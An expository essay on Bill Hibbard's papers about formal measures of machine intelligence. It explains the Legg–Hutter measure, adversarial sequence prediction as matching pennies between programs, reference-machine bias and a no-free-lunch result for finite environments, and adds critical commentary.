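# Bill Hibbard on formal measures of intelligence and adversarial sequence prediction

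## The Legg–Hutter measure and the prediction of sequences

A formal measure of intelligence is a mathematical definition that scores any possible agent, whether a person, an animal or a computer program, on how well it performs a precisely described set of tasks. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the best-known one in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006) and expanded on it in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Their measure adds up an agent's performance over every environment a computer could simulate, giving simple environments more weight than complex ones.

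Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the principal author of Vis5D and VisAD, two systems for visualizing weather simulations and other scientific data, according to ACM SIGGRAPH's history archive. He also ran the SSEC Machine Intelligence Project at the university's Space Science and Engineering Center, which studied how to create intelligent machines and how they would affect society. Three of his short papers examine and revise the Legg–Hutter measure. In *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* (2008), he asks who wins when one program tries to predict another's next digit and the other tries to prevent it. In *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (December 2009), he asks how much an agent's score depends on the choice and weighting of environments. In *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (2011), he asks whether the hardest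 set of environments an agent can pass would be a better measure of its intelligence. The 2009 paper grew out of *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, a two-page paper for the AGI-09 conference on artificial general intelligence, and an extended version dated December 2008.

### Agents, environments and rewards

Legg and Hutter distil a range of psychologists' definitions into their own: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal setting comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The agent responds with an action, the environment sends the next observation and reward, and the exchange continues without end. Either side may behave randomly, so the agent π is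 formally a rule that gives the probability of each possible action, given everything that has happened so far, and the environment μ is a similar rule for observations and rewards.

The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as it can. We can't explain a task in words to an arbitrary machine, but we can reward it for doing the task, as a trainer rewards a dog for doing a trick. Different environments give rewards for different things, so this one goal covers both winning at chess and solving a puzzle.

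One of their examples is a coin game. In each round someone tosses two coins, and the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 of them will land heads, earning 1 for a right guess and nothing for a wrong one. The player is the agent, and the coins and payouts are the environment. With fair coins the best policy is to guess 1 every time, which is right in half the rounds, compared with a quarter each for 0 and 2. With heavily biased coins another guess may be better, and a player who keeps count will eventually switch to it.

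Which of two agents earns more reward can depend on how many rounds are counted. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first has about 90 and the second 36. After 1,000 rounds the second leads, by 936 to about 900. Reinforcement learning usually handles this by shrinking rewards by a constant factor for each round of delay, but with a factor of 0.95 an agent plans only about 20 rounds ahead, and someone has to choose the factor. Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition, so they admit only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, however long the interaction lasts.

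Hibbard writes the time preference out separately. He multiplies the reward at step i by a weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. In his notation the value of agent π in environment μ is the expected weighted sum

V(π, μ) = E(w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …),

which always lies between 0 and 1.

### Machines and the length of programs

A Turing machine is an idealized computer that follows a finite set of rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape, one step at a time. A universal Turing machine can run any program, including programs that imitate other Turing machines. The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, so Legg and Hutter fix one universal machine, the reference machine, and measure all program lengths on it.

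A finite state machine is far weaker than a Turing machine. It has a fixed number of internal states and no tape, so its current state is its only memory of the past. A turnstile with two states, open and shut, is a simple example. An environment of this kind can be written as a table that lists the next state, observation and reward for each state and action. Legg and Hutter's measure uses Turing machines, and Hibbard's 2009 paper adapts it to finite state machines.

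The measure covers every environment whose probabilities a program can compute, including random ones. For example, a very short program can compute that each toss of a coin has probability 1/2 of landing heads, even though no program can print a typical infinite sequence of tosses. The measure excludes environments that have no finite description, in which nobody could test an agent on a computer.

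Kolmogorov complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object on the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. Most long strings have no such short program, because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 programs shorter than n bits. For an environment μ, the complexity K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ's probabilities. Changing the reference machine changes these lengths by at most a constant, the length of a program that lets one machine simulate the other. Hibbard showed that the choice of machine can still determine an agent's score.

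### The formula

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter favor the simple ones and appeal to Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simplest of the explanations that fit the data. Ask someone for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 and the expected answer is 10. Yet the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also yields 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. An intelligence test that marks 10 as correct rewards the use of Occam's razor, and Legg and Hutter want their measure to do the same on average. Each extra bit in an environment's shortest program halves its weight:

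Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is how well the agent π does in μ, and 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight given to μ. Legg and Hutter call the total, Υ(π), the agent's universal intelligence.

The infinite sum in Υ(π) is bounded because the reference machine is a prefix machine, meaning that no valid program on it is the beginning of another. If each bit is chosen by tossing a fair coin, a particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^(−n). No single run of tosses can produce two different programs, since one would then be the beginning of the other, so the probabilities of all the programs add up to at most 1 (Kraft's inequality). Only the shortest program for each environment counts toward its weight, so the weights total at most 1. Since every value is at most 1, Υ(π) lies between 0 and 1.

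A simple environment with K = 3 has a weight of 1/8, and a complex one with K = 10 has a weight of 1/1024. An agent that improves from 0.5 to 0.6 in the simple environment gains 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.0125. An agent that goes from complete failure to a perfect result in the complex one, from 0 to 1, gains about 0.001. It would have to do the same in thirteen environments of that complexity to match the first agent's gain.

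A complex environment is not necessarily difficult. Legg and Hutter describe one with intricate observations that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so even doing nothing is an optimal policy. They still weight environments by complexity, because Occam's razor concerns the simplicity of hypotheses about the world, not how hard it is to earn rewards there.

Specialists do badly under this formula. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue has a high value in the chess environment, but chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the best reward after each observation and takes that action nine times out of ten. They rank that learner below one whose table covers the last two rounds, which can discover, for instance, that an environment rewards alternating between "up" and "down".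 These rankings rest on informal argument because nobody can calculate the scores. Υ depends on K, and no program computes K for every input. In their 2006 paper, Legg and Hutter suggest replacing K with a measure that also counts a program's running time, which would make practical tests possible.

### AIXI

AIXI, an idealized agent that Hutter had defined some years before, gets the highest possible score. It starts with every computable environment μ as a hypothesis, with prior probability proportional to 2^(−K(μ)), and updates those probabilities as observations and rewards come in. Before each action, it considers every possible future under each hypothesis and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. Its prior uses the same weights as Υ, so an agent that maximizes expected reward under that prior also maximizes Υ, provided that both use the same reference machine. Because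 Legg and Hutter derived Υ from a ranking of agents that Hutter had built around AIXI, AIXI's top score is not independent evidence that Υ measures intelligence.

AIXI ranks first on the measure, but it does not do best in every environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn. He hands over the note after a "Yes" and keeps it after a "No". By the thirteenth note any sensible player says "Yes", and on the thirteenth "Yes" the questioner shoots the player. A player who has missed the pattern and says "No" survives. AIXI would fare no better than the sensible player there. The claim that AIXI is optimal is about its weighted total across environments. Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), reports two further results of Hutter's: no agent does at least as well as AIXI in all environments and strictly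 better in one, and AIXI's behavior converges to the optimum wherever any general agent's can. No computer can run AIXI, because it depends on K. Even if K were known, the search through possible futures would take far too long.

### What a computable predictor can learn

Hibbard treats sequence prediction as an important part of intelligence because an agent must predict rewards in order to maximize them. In the simplest case, an environment produces a fixed sequence of 0s and 1s, the agent's action is a guess at the next digit, and each correct guess earns a reward. In his thesis, Legg calls such learning passive because the guesses have no effect on what comes next. An astronomer predicting the planets learns passively in this sense, unlike a chess player, whose moves affect the game. Every sequence that a program can print defines an environment of this kind, so skill at prediction counts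 directly toward Υ.

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described a method that rapidly learns to predict any computable sequence, but the method is uncomputable. Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) examines what computable predictors can do. A predictor here is a program that takes the digits so far, always halts, and returns 0 or 1 as its prediction of the next digit. It learns to predict a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, whether or not anyone knows when that happens. Under this generous standard, a predictor that always answers 0 learns every sequence that eventually becomes all 0s, however complicated the beginning.

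Even by this standard, no computable predictor learns every computable sequence. The proof is a diagonal argument that builds a counterexample from any given predictor p. The first digit of the sequence is the opposite of p's first guess, and each later digit is the opposite of what p guesses after seeing the digits before it. A program can generate this sequence because p always halts, so the sequence is computable, yet p is wrong about every digit. For example, if p guesses 0 first and then repeats the last digit it saw, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which almost any other predictor would learn. Random guessing does not help p, because the program can estimate which digit p is less likely to guess and print that one, which keeps p's success rate at roughly one half or below.

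The program for the sequence that p fails to predict is only a fixed number of bits longer than p, because it only adds an instruction to reverse p's guesses. Every simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence. Legg concludes that a predictor able to learn all sequences of complexity up to n must have a complexity of about n or more, so he answers no to the question in his title. He also shows that for large enough n, such predictors exist but no proof in a given formal system can identify one, a limit similar to Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

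His Lemma 6.2 locates the difficulty. Let f be a running-time bound, that is, a computable increasing function such as 2ⁿ, and consider the sequences for which some program prints the nth digit in fewer than f(n) steps for all large enough n. One single predictor learns all of them. Legg proves this for 2ⁿ and remarks that faster-growing computable functions would serve as well; Hibbard restates the lemma for every computable increasing f. The predictor works by brute force:

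1. Given the first n digits, it runs every program of length n or less for f(n+1) steps.
2. It keeps the programs that have printed at least n+1 digits and have the first n right.
3. It puts the survivors in a fixed order, shorter programs first, and predicts the next digit of the first one. If there are no survivors, it predicts 1.

Let q be the first program in that order that prints the true sequence within the time limit. From some round on, q is always on the list. Only finitely many programs come before it, and each can cause at most one more error, because a program that prints a wrong digit no longer matches the sequence and never returns to the list. After those errors, every prediction is right.

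The lemma is consistent with the diagonal argument, which still yields a sequence on which the brute-force predictor is always wrong. No program can print this sequence within the bound f, or the predictor would have learned it. All the sequences that defeat the predictor take an enormous amount of computation to produce. The predictor also needs a great deal of computation, since it must run about 2^(n+1) programs for f(n+1) steps each to make a single guess.

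Hibbard compares these amounts of computation with the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe has performed at most 10^120 elementary operations. The bound 2ⁿ passes that figure at about the 400th digit, so by Lloyd's estimate the brute-force predictor for 2ⁿ can learn any sequence that a physical process could generate, but nothing in the universe could run it. Legg considers prediction in the limit trivial when the sequences have a time bound but the predictors don't, and he suggests restricting both. Hibbard leaves open whether a predictor that is feasible to run could learn every sequence the universe can produce. He then proves a counterpart of the lemma for a game in which the source of the digits reacts to the guesses.

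## A prediction game between two programs

The sequences in Legg's lemma stay the same whatever the predictor guesses. In *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, Hibbard replaces the sequence with an opponent, because a realistic environment contains other agents whose rewards depend on reducing the predictor's.

### The rules

An evader and a predictor, both programs, each choose 0 or 1 in every round. Neither sees the other's current choice, but each sees all the opponent's earlier ones. The predictor wins the round if the two digits match, and the evader wins if they differ. If the evader e plays x₁, x₂, … and the predictor p plays y₁, y₂, …, then

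xₙ₊₁ = e(y₁ … yₙ) and yₙ₊₁ = p(x₁ … xₙ).

Both programs must always halt with an answer. The predictor learns to predict the evader if it wins every round from some point on, no matter how many it lost earlier. The same condition defines when the evader learns to evade the predictor.

An evader might play 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, regardless of the guesses. A predictor that opens with 1 and then repeats the evader's last digit plays 1, 0, 1, 0 and loses every round. A predictor that opens with 0 and then flips the evader's last digit plays 0, 1, 0, 1 and wins every round.

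Some pairs never reach a point where one program wins every round. For example, the evader might open with 0 and then play the opposite of the predictor's last guess, while the predictor opens with 0 and then repeats the evader's last digit. The evader then plays 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 and the predictor plays 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. They win alternate rounds forever, so neither learns in Hibbard's sense.

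### Proposition 1 and its proof

Let f be a running-time bound. Proposition 1 states that a single predictor learns to predict every evader that runs within f, and that a single evader learns to evade every predictor that runs within f. (An evader's running time can depend on the guesses it receives, and Hibbard corrected his definition of it in 2011.) The predictor uses the brute-force method of Legg's lemma, except that the candidates are evader programs, which respond to guesses. After n rounds, it runs the candidates of length n or less for up to f(n+1) steps, giving each one the guesses the predictor has made so far. As before, it then follows the first candidate, in a fixed order, whose outputs match the evader's past outputs.

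For example, suppose the evader plays 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and the list of candidates begins with three programs: "always 0", "0, then the opposite of the predictor's last guess", and the true evader. In round 1 the predictor follows "always 0" and is right. In round 2 it guesses 0 again, but the evader plays 1, which rules out "always 0". The second candidate fits both rounds, because it would also have played 0 and then 1. The predictor's last guess was 0, so this candidate would play 1 next. The predictor guesses 1 in round 3, but the evader plays 0, which rules out the second candidate. From round 4 on, the predictor follows the true evader and wins every round.

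The general proof follows Legg's in showing that, from some round on, each of the finitely many candidates ahead of the true program can cause at most one more error. This still holds in the game because later guesses cannot change what a discarded candidate would have played in earlier rounds, so it stays discarded. Hibbard calls the order of the candidates lexicographical, but it has to list shorter programs first, because in dictionary order infinitely many strings (0, 00, 000 and so on) come before 1.

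The evader's half of the proposition needs no new proof, because a program that can predict its opponent's next digit can either match it or play the opposite. Hibbard therefore takes the brute-force predictor and flips its output. The resulting evader simulates predictors to predict its opponent's next guess, then plays the other digit.

The two halves are consistent, even though the universal predictor and the universal evader cannot both win when they meet. Each is only sure to beat opponents that run within f, and neither runs within f itself, because each has to simulate many programs for f(n+1) steps before choosing a digit. A predictor built for a large enough bound g beats the universal evader for f, an evader built for a still larger bound beats that predictor, and so on without end. Hibbard calls this a computational resources arms race.

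The required advantage is enormous. With f(n) = 2ⁿ and n = 20, the predictor runs about 2 million programs for up to 2 million steps each, a total of up to about 4 trillion steps for one guess. Each additional round roughly quadruples the work, so at about the 200th guess it exceeds Lloyd's estimate of all the computation in the history of the universe.

Hibbard describes the paper's intuitive point as the idea that agents with greater computational resources will win. The proposition is narrower, because it covers a player that can simulate all its possible opponents and knows the bound they obey, not one that merely has twice its opponent's computing time. Computing time is also not enough without a suitable method. A predictor that calculated for a trillion steps in each round and then guessed the evader's previous digit would still lose to an evader that alternated between 0 and 1.

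### Random and pseudo-random play

A player that tosses a fair coin for each digit wins half the rounds on average, whatever the opponent does, because the opponent can simulate the player's program but not the next toss. Pseudo-random digits don't give this protection, because a program computes them from a starting number, the seed, and that program is one of the candidates on the list. If the seed has 32 bits, there are about 4 billion possibilities. Each observed digit rules out roughly half of those that remain, so a few dozen rounds are usually enough to identify the seed. Good generators use far longer seeds, which makes the search infeasible in practice, though Proposition 1 still applies to them.

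Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia (2015) point out in *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies* that it is easy not to lose this game but much harder not to miss a chance to win. For example, against the evader that plays 0, 1, 0, 1, a coin tosser wins half the rounds, while the simple flipping rule wins them all.

### The lookup-table experiments

Hibbard wrote a program to find out whether the arms race also occurs with modest resources. Both players learn from tables of past play, and the size of a player's table represents its computing resources. Each table entry counts how often a particular run of up to five rounds has occurred. To choose a digit, a player looks up the most recent rounds and checks what the opponent has tended to play next. The predictor plays that digit and the evader plays the other. A player with a larger table can track longer patterns. The code is in an appendix to Hibbard's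 *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

In the published settings, each player starts with about a fifth of a full table, and each win moves two blocks of four entries from the loser to the winner. About once in 100 rounds, a player ignores its table and moves at random, so that the experiments don't all end the same way. Another setting lets the tables grow over time, to imitate games in which both players can gain.

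Hibbard reports that over a broad range of settings, one side eventually got all the table space and kept it. When he made random moves more frequent, neither side could keep all of it. He doesn't provide a table of results, the number of runs or a list of the settings he tried, so readers have only his summary and the code.

Much of the instability follows from the rule that winners take resources from losers, because under that rule luck alone can empty one side's table. If the tables were useless and every round were a fair coin toss, a lead of 35 wins would still empty the loser's table with the printed settings. By the standard formula for a gambler's ruin, one side would reach that lead after about 1,200 rounds on average.

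The loser fails to recover because a player with an empty table always plays 0, apart from occasional random moves, and any opponent with a working table can exploit this. Hibbard states in the code's comments that the instability requires a fixed move here, and that a random move would let the loser back into the game. A loser that chose its moves at random would win half the remaining rounds and regain table space. The experiments show that a player with no memory and a predictable default move does not recover, which is a much weaker result than a general law about computing resources.

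A cleaner test would give the players tables of unequal but constant size and count the wins. Hibbard's program can run this test, since one setting controls the initial advantage and another can reduce the transfer to zero, but he reports no such run. Work on older machines suggests that the method can matter more than the amount of machinery. In the 1950s D. W. Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon each built a machine to play this game against people. When Breazu, Volovici and colleagues recreated both in software, Shannon's simpler machine beat Hagelbarger's, and the group's own simple predictor beat them both. Hibbard allows for this by counting the quality of an algorithm as a computational resource, but that makes the claim that greater resources win almost true by definition.

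### From the game to inequality

Hibbard says that financial markets, economic competition, war and politics all include variants of the game. He considers the arms race a reasonable explanation for the growth of income inequality since the start of the information economy, and expects more economic and political inequality as information systems become more intelligent. He worries that AI could give control to a small group of humans, whereas the more familiar worry is that machines will take control from humans. In the slides for his 2008 talk, he describes the conflict as "an elite vs the mass" and adds that the market won't need the mass as workers or soldiers.

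The feedback Hibbard describes can occur. A trading firm that predicts prices well can spend its profits on faster computers and better programmers, and then predict prices better still. But a whole economy is very different from the game, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss and the loser has to keep playing. Most trade benefits both parties, and a saver who keeps losing to professional traders can stop trading. Hibbard's growth setting addresses part of this, but he notes in a code comment that instability is impossible if the tables grow too fast, which weakens his argument. That may only reflect the program's design, since tables have a maximum size and a full table can take nothing more from the loser. Hibbard also offers no data on incomes and does not compare his explanation with others, so the game provides a possible mechanism for inequality but no evidence of how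 large its effect has been.

Three years later, Hibbard turned the idea into an explicit hypothesis in *Societies of Intelligent Agents* (2011). The paper begins with language, which he treats as a low-bandwidth channel that helps agents earn reward. One agent is an effective teacher of another if opening the channel, rather than leaving it silent, multiplies the pupil's expected reward by at least some constant greater than 1. The pupil has learned the language once it can teach a third agent equally well. This condition excludes an oracle that merely announces future rewards, because the pupil must acquire something it can pass on.

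Agents in this model can sell information to one another for reward. Hibbard then lets them buy information-processing capacity as well, and predicts that such a free market will be unstable and that the agents' intelligence will diverge widely. He argues that human brains now have roughly equal capacity, but that technology will probably let people buy more during this century. Wealthy people could then buy greater intelligence, which would bring them more wealth. The most intelligent people might speak languages that others could never learn, and people of different intelligence might have different legal rights. Hibbard proposes requiring a license for any human or machine with greater than natural human intelligence, on condition that its values meet certain altruistic standards.

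Hibbard cites the 2008 experiments as "some evidence" for the hypothesis, but the evidence is weak because the winner in those experiments takes capacity from the loser without giving up any reward in return. In a market, the buyer gives reward to the seller. Whether the rich pull further ahead then depends on how much extra reward each unit of capacity brings. If the second unit brings much less than the first, the poor gain more from a purchase than the rich do. Hibbard specifies no such relationship and runs no simulation of the market. He mentions a society of programs built by Eric Baum, in which agents traded reward for computation and together learned to solve a block-stacking problem and Rubik's cube. Hibbard contrasts this trade, which served a common task, with human society, where people have separate goals.

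### Matching pennies and Turing tests

Game theorists call Hibbard's game matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. Hibbard had suggested that future conferences hold competitions between AI systems at the game, and by 2011 Tim Tyler was running a web tournament for algorithms. In July of that year David Dowe (2011), of Monash University, wrote to Hibbard under the heading *Compression/prediction inference in intelligence, Matching pennies, elusive model paradox*. "Elusive model paradox" is Dowe's name for the repeated game. In 2008 he had described a variant in which one infers a model from the digits so far, uses it to find the most probable next digit, and writes down the other one. Each new digit therefore refutes the model that the earlier digits support. Dowe compares this to leaving a trail that surprises one's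 pursuers at every step. The result is the diagonal sequence from Legg's proof if the method of choosing the model is computable, but Dowe obtains a new non-computable number if the method is ideal and uncomputable.

After the correspondence, Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues including Dowe and Hibbard wrote a joint paper, *Turing Tests with Turing Machines* (2012), on what a Turing test would look like without people. In Alan Turing's original test, a human judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. In the simplest new version, a reference machine and the machine under test exchange digits, and a payoff table sets the score for each pair of digits. If both machines earn a point whenever they agree, they can settle on one digit and the test reveals little. The payoffs of matching pennies keep them opposed, so a machine has to predict its opponent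 and avoid being predictable. The test is useless for machines with a truly random source, since they win half their rounds against any opponent.

Even when the players are deterministic machines, the game does not rank them consistently. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give an example with three players, described here as predictors. When they are evaders, they play the opposite digits.

- The constant player always plays 1.
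- The copier opens with 0 and then repeats the opponent's opening digit forever.
- The contrarian opens with 0 and then plays the opposite of the opponent's opening digit forever.

When each pair of programs plays in both roles, the copier beats the constant player and the constant player beats the contrarian. But the copier and the contrarian tie, because each wins as the evader. A machine's score therefore depends on which opponents it plays.

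One remedy in the paper is to let the population of opponents improve in stages. The first population consists of machines drawn at random, mostly simple ones, which play against each other. Machines that score well become more likely to be drawn at the next stage, so later scores depend increasingly on results against strong players. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues consider the full procedure intractable and suggest approximating it with a rating system like that used in chess, in which a win against a strong opponent counts for more.

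### Agents that model themselves

Hibbard also saw two design problems in the game. An agent in an arms race should know how much more computing power would help it, and it should notice when a stronger opponent is predicting its moves.

The usual method of planning handles the first problem badly. An agent looks ahead, calculates what each action would lead to, and picks the best. To value a faster processor in this way, it would have to calculate what it would do with the faster processor, using the slow one, while the world carried on without waiting. Hibbard, in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* (2014), has the agent look back instead. For each past action, it adds up the utility that actually followed, where utility is a number between 0 and 1 that says how good a situation is. Later utilities count for less, by a factor γ for each step of delay. For an action at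 step i, evaluated at step t, the result is

(uᵢ + γuᵢ₊₁ + … + γ^(t−i)uₜ) / (1 − γ^(t−i+1)).

The denominator scales up short records so that they are comparable with an endless one. If γ is 0.5 and utilities of 1, 0 and 1 have followed an action, its value is 1.25/0.875, or about 1.43 out of a possible 2. The agent treats these values as further observations, learns a model that predicts them, and takes the action with the highest predicted value. It can then learn from experience that acquiring resources tends to lead to higher utility. Hibbard compares this with a finding by D. R. Ferreira that a chess program's rating depends in a fairly regular way on how many moves ahead it searches. People can therefore estimate an improved program's strength before building it. An agent that has never added to its resources has no experience of its own to learn from, so its first estimates would be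 little more than guesses.

Hibbard takes up the second problem in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. Suppose an agent is playing matching pennies against a stronger one that has learned to predict it. If the weaker agent's model is accurate, it will forecast a loss for both heads and tails. That forecast is a sign that something is predicting the agent, and the sensible response is to choose at random. Hibbard therefore adds "choose at random" to the list of actions. When the agent learns the value of its actions, it records only that it randomized, not which move came up, so it can discover that randomizing works better even when every definite move loses. The source of randomness must be truly random and hidden from other agents. Hibbard considers the situation hopeless for an agent with no private information.

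His rule for setting the odds can make the agent choose a worse action. For each action, the agent draws one of the action's possible values, with a probability proportional to the value multiplied by its likelihood, and then takes the action with the highest draw. Suppose one action always brings a value of 1, while another brings 2 a quarter of the time and otherwise 0, for an average of 0.5. The agent can never draw 0, so it always draws 2 for the second action and chooses it. The damage is limited because the agent also learns how well randomizing has worked and can stop doing it. Hibbard adds that the special action may be unnecessary, since a capable agent could work out that it should find a source of random numbers and keep them secret.

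## How the choice and weighting of environments decide the score

Matching pennies is one of infinitely many environments that count toward the Legg–Hutter measure. Its weight depends on the reference machine, though Legg and Hutter expect program lengths to differ by at most a small constant between "reasonable" machines. In his 2009 paper, Hibbard shows that with some universal machines, a single environment still determines every agent's score. He also shows that if all environments of a certain finite kind have equal weight, every agent gets the same score.

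### A machine rigged for one environment

Take any environment μ and any margin ε above 0. According to Hibbard's Proposition 1, there is a reference machine on which every agent π satisfies

V(π, μ)/2 ≤ Υ(π) < V(π, μ)/2 + ε.

Half of the agent's value in μ therefore fixes its score, and all other environments together add less than ε. The proof builds the machine from an ordinary one, U₀:

1. Choose a whole number n for which 2^(−n) is less than ε. If ε is 0.001, n = 10 is enough, because 2^(−10) is about 0.00098.
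2. Let the one-bit program "1" compute μ.
3. Let every program that starts with between 1 and n zeros and then a 1 run forever without a result.
4. If a program starts with n + 1 zeros, remove them and run the rest on U₀.

The new machine is still universal, since it can run any U₀ program that has eleven zeros added in front. The complexity of μ is now 1, so its weight is 1/2. The complexity of every other environment rises by eleven bits, which divides its weight by 2,048. The weights on U₀ added up to at most 1, so the weights of the other environments now add up to at most 1/2,048, or about 0.0005.

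Suppose one agent has a value of 0.9 in μ and 0 in every other environment, so it scores 0.45. Another agent has a value of 0.5 in μ and a perfect 1 in every other environment, which no real agent could achieve because some environments never give any reward. This second agent still scores less than 0.251, far below the first, even though the measure is meant to favor success in a wide range of environments.

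This is consistent with Legg and Hutter's point about the constant. Eleven bits add little to the length of a long program, but they change its weight by a large factor because the weights are powers of 2.

Rigging can also put another agent above AIXI, whose top score depends on using the same reference machine as the measure. Hibbard imagines an environment containing a finite table of what AIXI, using U₀, might do in, for example, its first 100 rounds. In each of those rounds, the environment gives AIXI a reward of 0 and a rival agent a reward of 1. A program can contain this table even though no program computes AIXI in general. If the first 100 rounds carry 90% of the time weight, AIXI's value in this environment is at most 0.1 and the rival's is at least 0.9. On the machine rigged for this environment, with ε = 0.001, AIXI scores below 0.051 and the rival scores at least 0.45.

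A milder form of the problem affects every reference machine. Because the weights have a finite total, a finite number of environments determines nearly all of the score. Hibbard points out that lucky actions in the early rounds of a few simple environments can give an agent a lead that a more intelligent agent cannot make up in difficult environments.

### A finite version of the measure

For his second result, Hibbard replaces Turing machines with finite state machines. Each environment is a table with n states and starts in state 1. The agent sees the observations and rewards but not the states. Its value V(π, f) in environment f is the expected weighted sum of its rewards over M(n) rounds. M(n) can be larger for machines with more states, so that agents have more time to learn complex environments.

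The measure covers all machines with between L and H states. Each size n has a total weight Wₙ, and these weights add up to 1. If there are |F(n)| machines with n states, each of them has an equal share of Wₙ, so the agent's score is

Σₙ (Wₙ / |F(n)|) Σ_f V(π, f),

where f runs over the machines with n states. The lower limit L prevents a few tiny environments from dominating the score. With two actions, two observations and two rewards, there are already 40^20, or about 10^32, different tables with ten states. The upper limit H makes the number of environments finite, so the weights no longer have to approach zero as complexity grows. Some tables differ only in their hidden states and behave identically. Hibbard counts them all, which gives more weight to behaviors that many tables produce.

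### Why all agents can get the same score

Hibbard then adds the no repeating state condition, under which an environment can never return to a state it has already been in. It must therefore have final states and must last at least M(n) rounds before it reaches one, so M(n) cannot exceed n. Hibbard states in Proposition 2 that if the measure includes only machines that meet this condition, every agent's score is the average of the possible rewards. With rewards of 0 and 1, a careful learner and an agent that always presses the same button both score 0.5.

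The smallest case has one round, two actions and four environments:

| Environment | Reward for left | Reward for right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 |

An agent that goes left earns 1 in C and D, and one that goes right earns 1 in B and D. Both average 0.5, as does any agent that chooses at random. This is because A and C differ only in the reward for going left, as do B and D, so every environment that rewards going left has a counterpart that does not.

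The general proof uses the same swap. For any state s and action a, we can group the machines that differ only in the reward for taking a in s. Within a group, the agent has the same experience until it takes that action in that state, so it has the same probability of doing so in any given round. Since s never comes back, the agent cannot use what it learns about the reward to earn it again. Every possible reward is equally common within the group, so the agent receives the average reward at that point, whatever its strategy. The same is true of every state and action, and therefore of every round. The time weights add to 1, so the total is again the average reward.

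The result depends on the condition. Suppose each environment in the table stays in its only state for two rounds, so the same rewards apply twice. An agent goes left first, then stays with left if it earned 1 and switches to right if it didn't. It earns 0, 1, 2 and 2 points in A, B, C and D, which is 5 out of a possible 8, or 0.625 per round. An agent that instead switches after a success and repeats a failure averages 0.375.

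Equal weights are just as necessary. In the one-round case, if C has a weight of 0.4 and the others have 0.2 each, going left scores 0.6 and going right scores 0.4. Machines of the same size must also have the same time limit and time weights, or a reward in one machine might count for more than the reward that should cancel it in another.

Hibbard modeled the result on David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 no free lunch theorem, which states that all optimization methods perform equally well on average over all finite problems, provided that they never try the same option twice. The no repeating state condition in Hibbard's result serves the same purpose as that requirement.

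### Does the universe ever repeat a state?

Hibbard concedes that the condition may seem artificial but argues that the physical universe satisfies it. The universe has a finite capacity for information, so he treats it as a finite state machine. By the second law of thermodynamics, it can never return to an earlier state as long as some irreversible process is always happening somewhere.

Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* derives the figure for the capacity from two physical limits. A system's energy limits how many elementary operations it can perform per second, and its entropy limits how many bits it can hold. Under these limits, all the matter and energy in the observable universe can have performed at most 10^120 operations since the Big Bang and can hold at most 10^90 bits. Hibbard's machine would therefore have up to 2^(10^90) states. Including gravity raises the number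 of bits to about 10^120, though Lloyd cautions that a proper calculation needs a full quantum theory of gravity.

The set of states these limits describe is not fixed, because Lloyd counts only the region from which information could have reached us, and that region includes more matter as the universe ages. A finite, deterministic machine that ran forever would eventually have to repeat a state, because it would run out of new ones. The second law of thermodynamics makes a return to an earlier state overwhelmingly unlikely over any realistic period, but not impossible. The universe has probably not repeated a state so far, since 10^120 operations could visit only a negligible fraction of 2^(10^90) states. Hibbard's condition is stronger, because it requires that the universe can never repeat a state.

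A universe can be predictable even if no state ever repeats. If each environment in the two-round example has a second state for round 2, with the same rewards as the first, no state repeats, yet the learning agent still averages 0.625. Hibbard's equal weighting also includes the twelve environments whose rewards change between the rounds. The agent averages about 0.458 in those, which brings its overall average to exactly 0.5. Learning doesn't help under this weighting because environments with stable rules count no more than those without them.

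### Weights that make learning possible

Hibbard concludes that a useful measure must weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past. Weighting by program length does this, because a short program has to apply the same few rules repeatedly. But Proposition 1 shows that program length on an arbitrary universal machine is an unreliable basis for weighting, so he proposes writing the environments in an ordinary programming language.

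In the extended version of the paper, Hibbard specifies a language with a fixed amount of memory and no recursion, so every environment is a finite state machine. Programs have a minimum and a maximum length, and random environments can use a source of truly random numbers. Actions, observations and rewards are all numbers. In a short program that mixes arithmetic with if-then rules, a small change in an action usually causes a small change in the result, though it occasionally causes a jump. If an agent has learned what a heater does at setting 3.0, it can guess what will happen at 3.1. Hibbard wants this bias because people also predict the physical world by comparing new situations with similar ones from the past.

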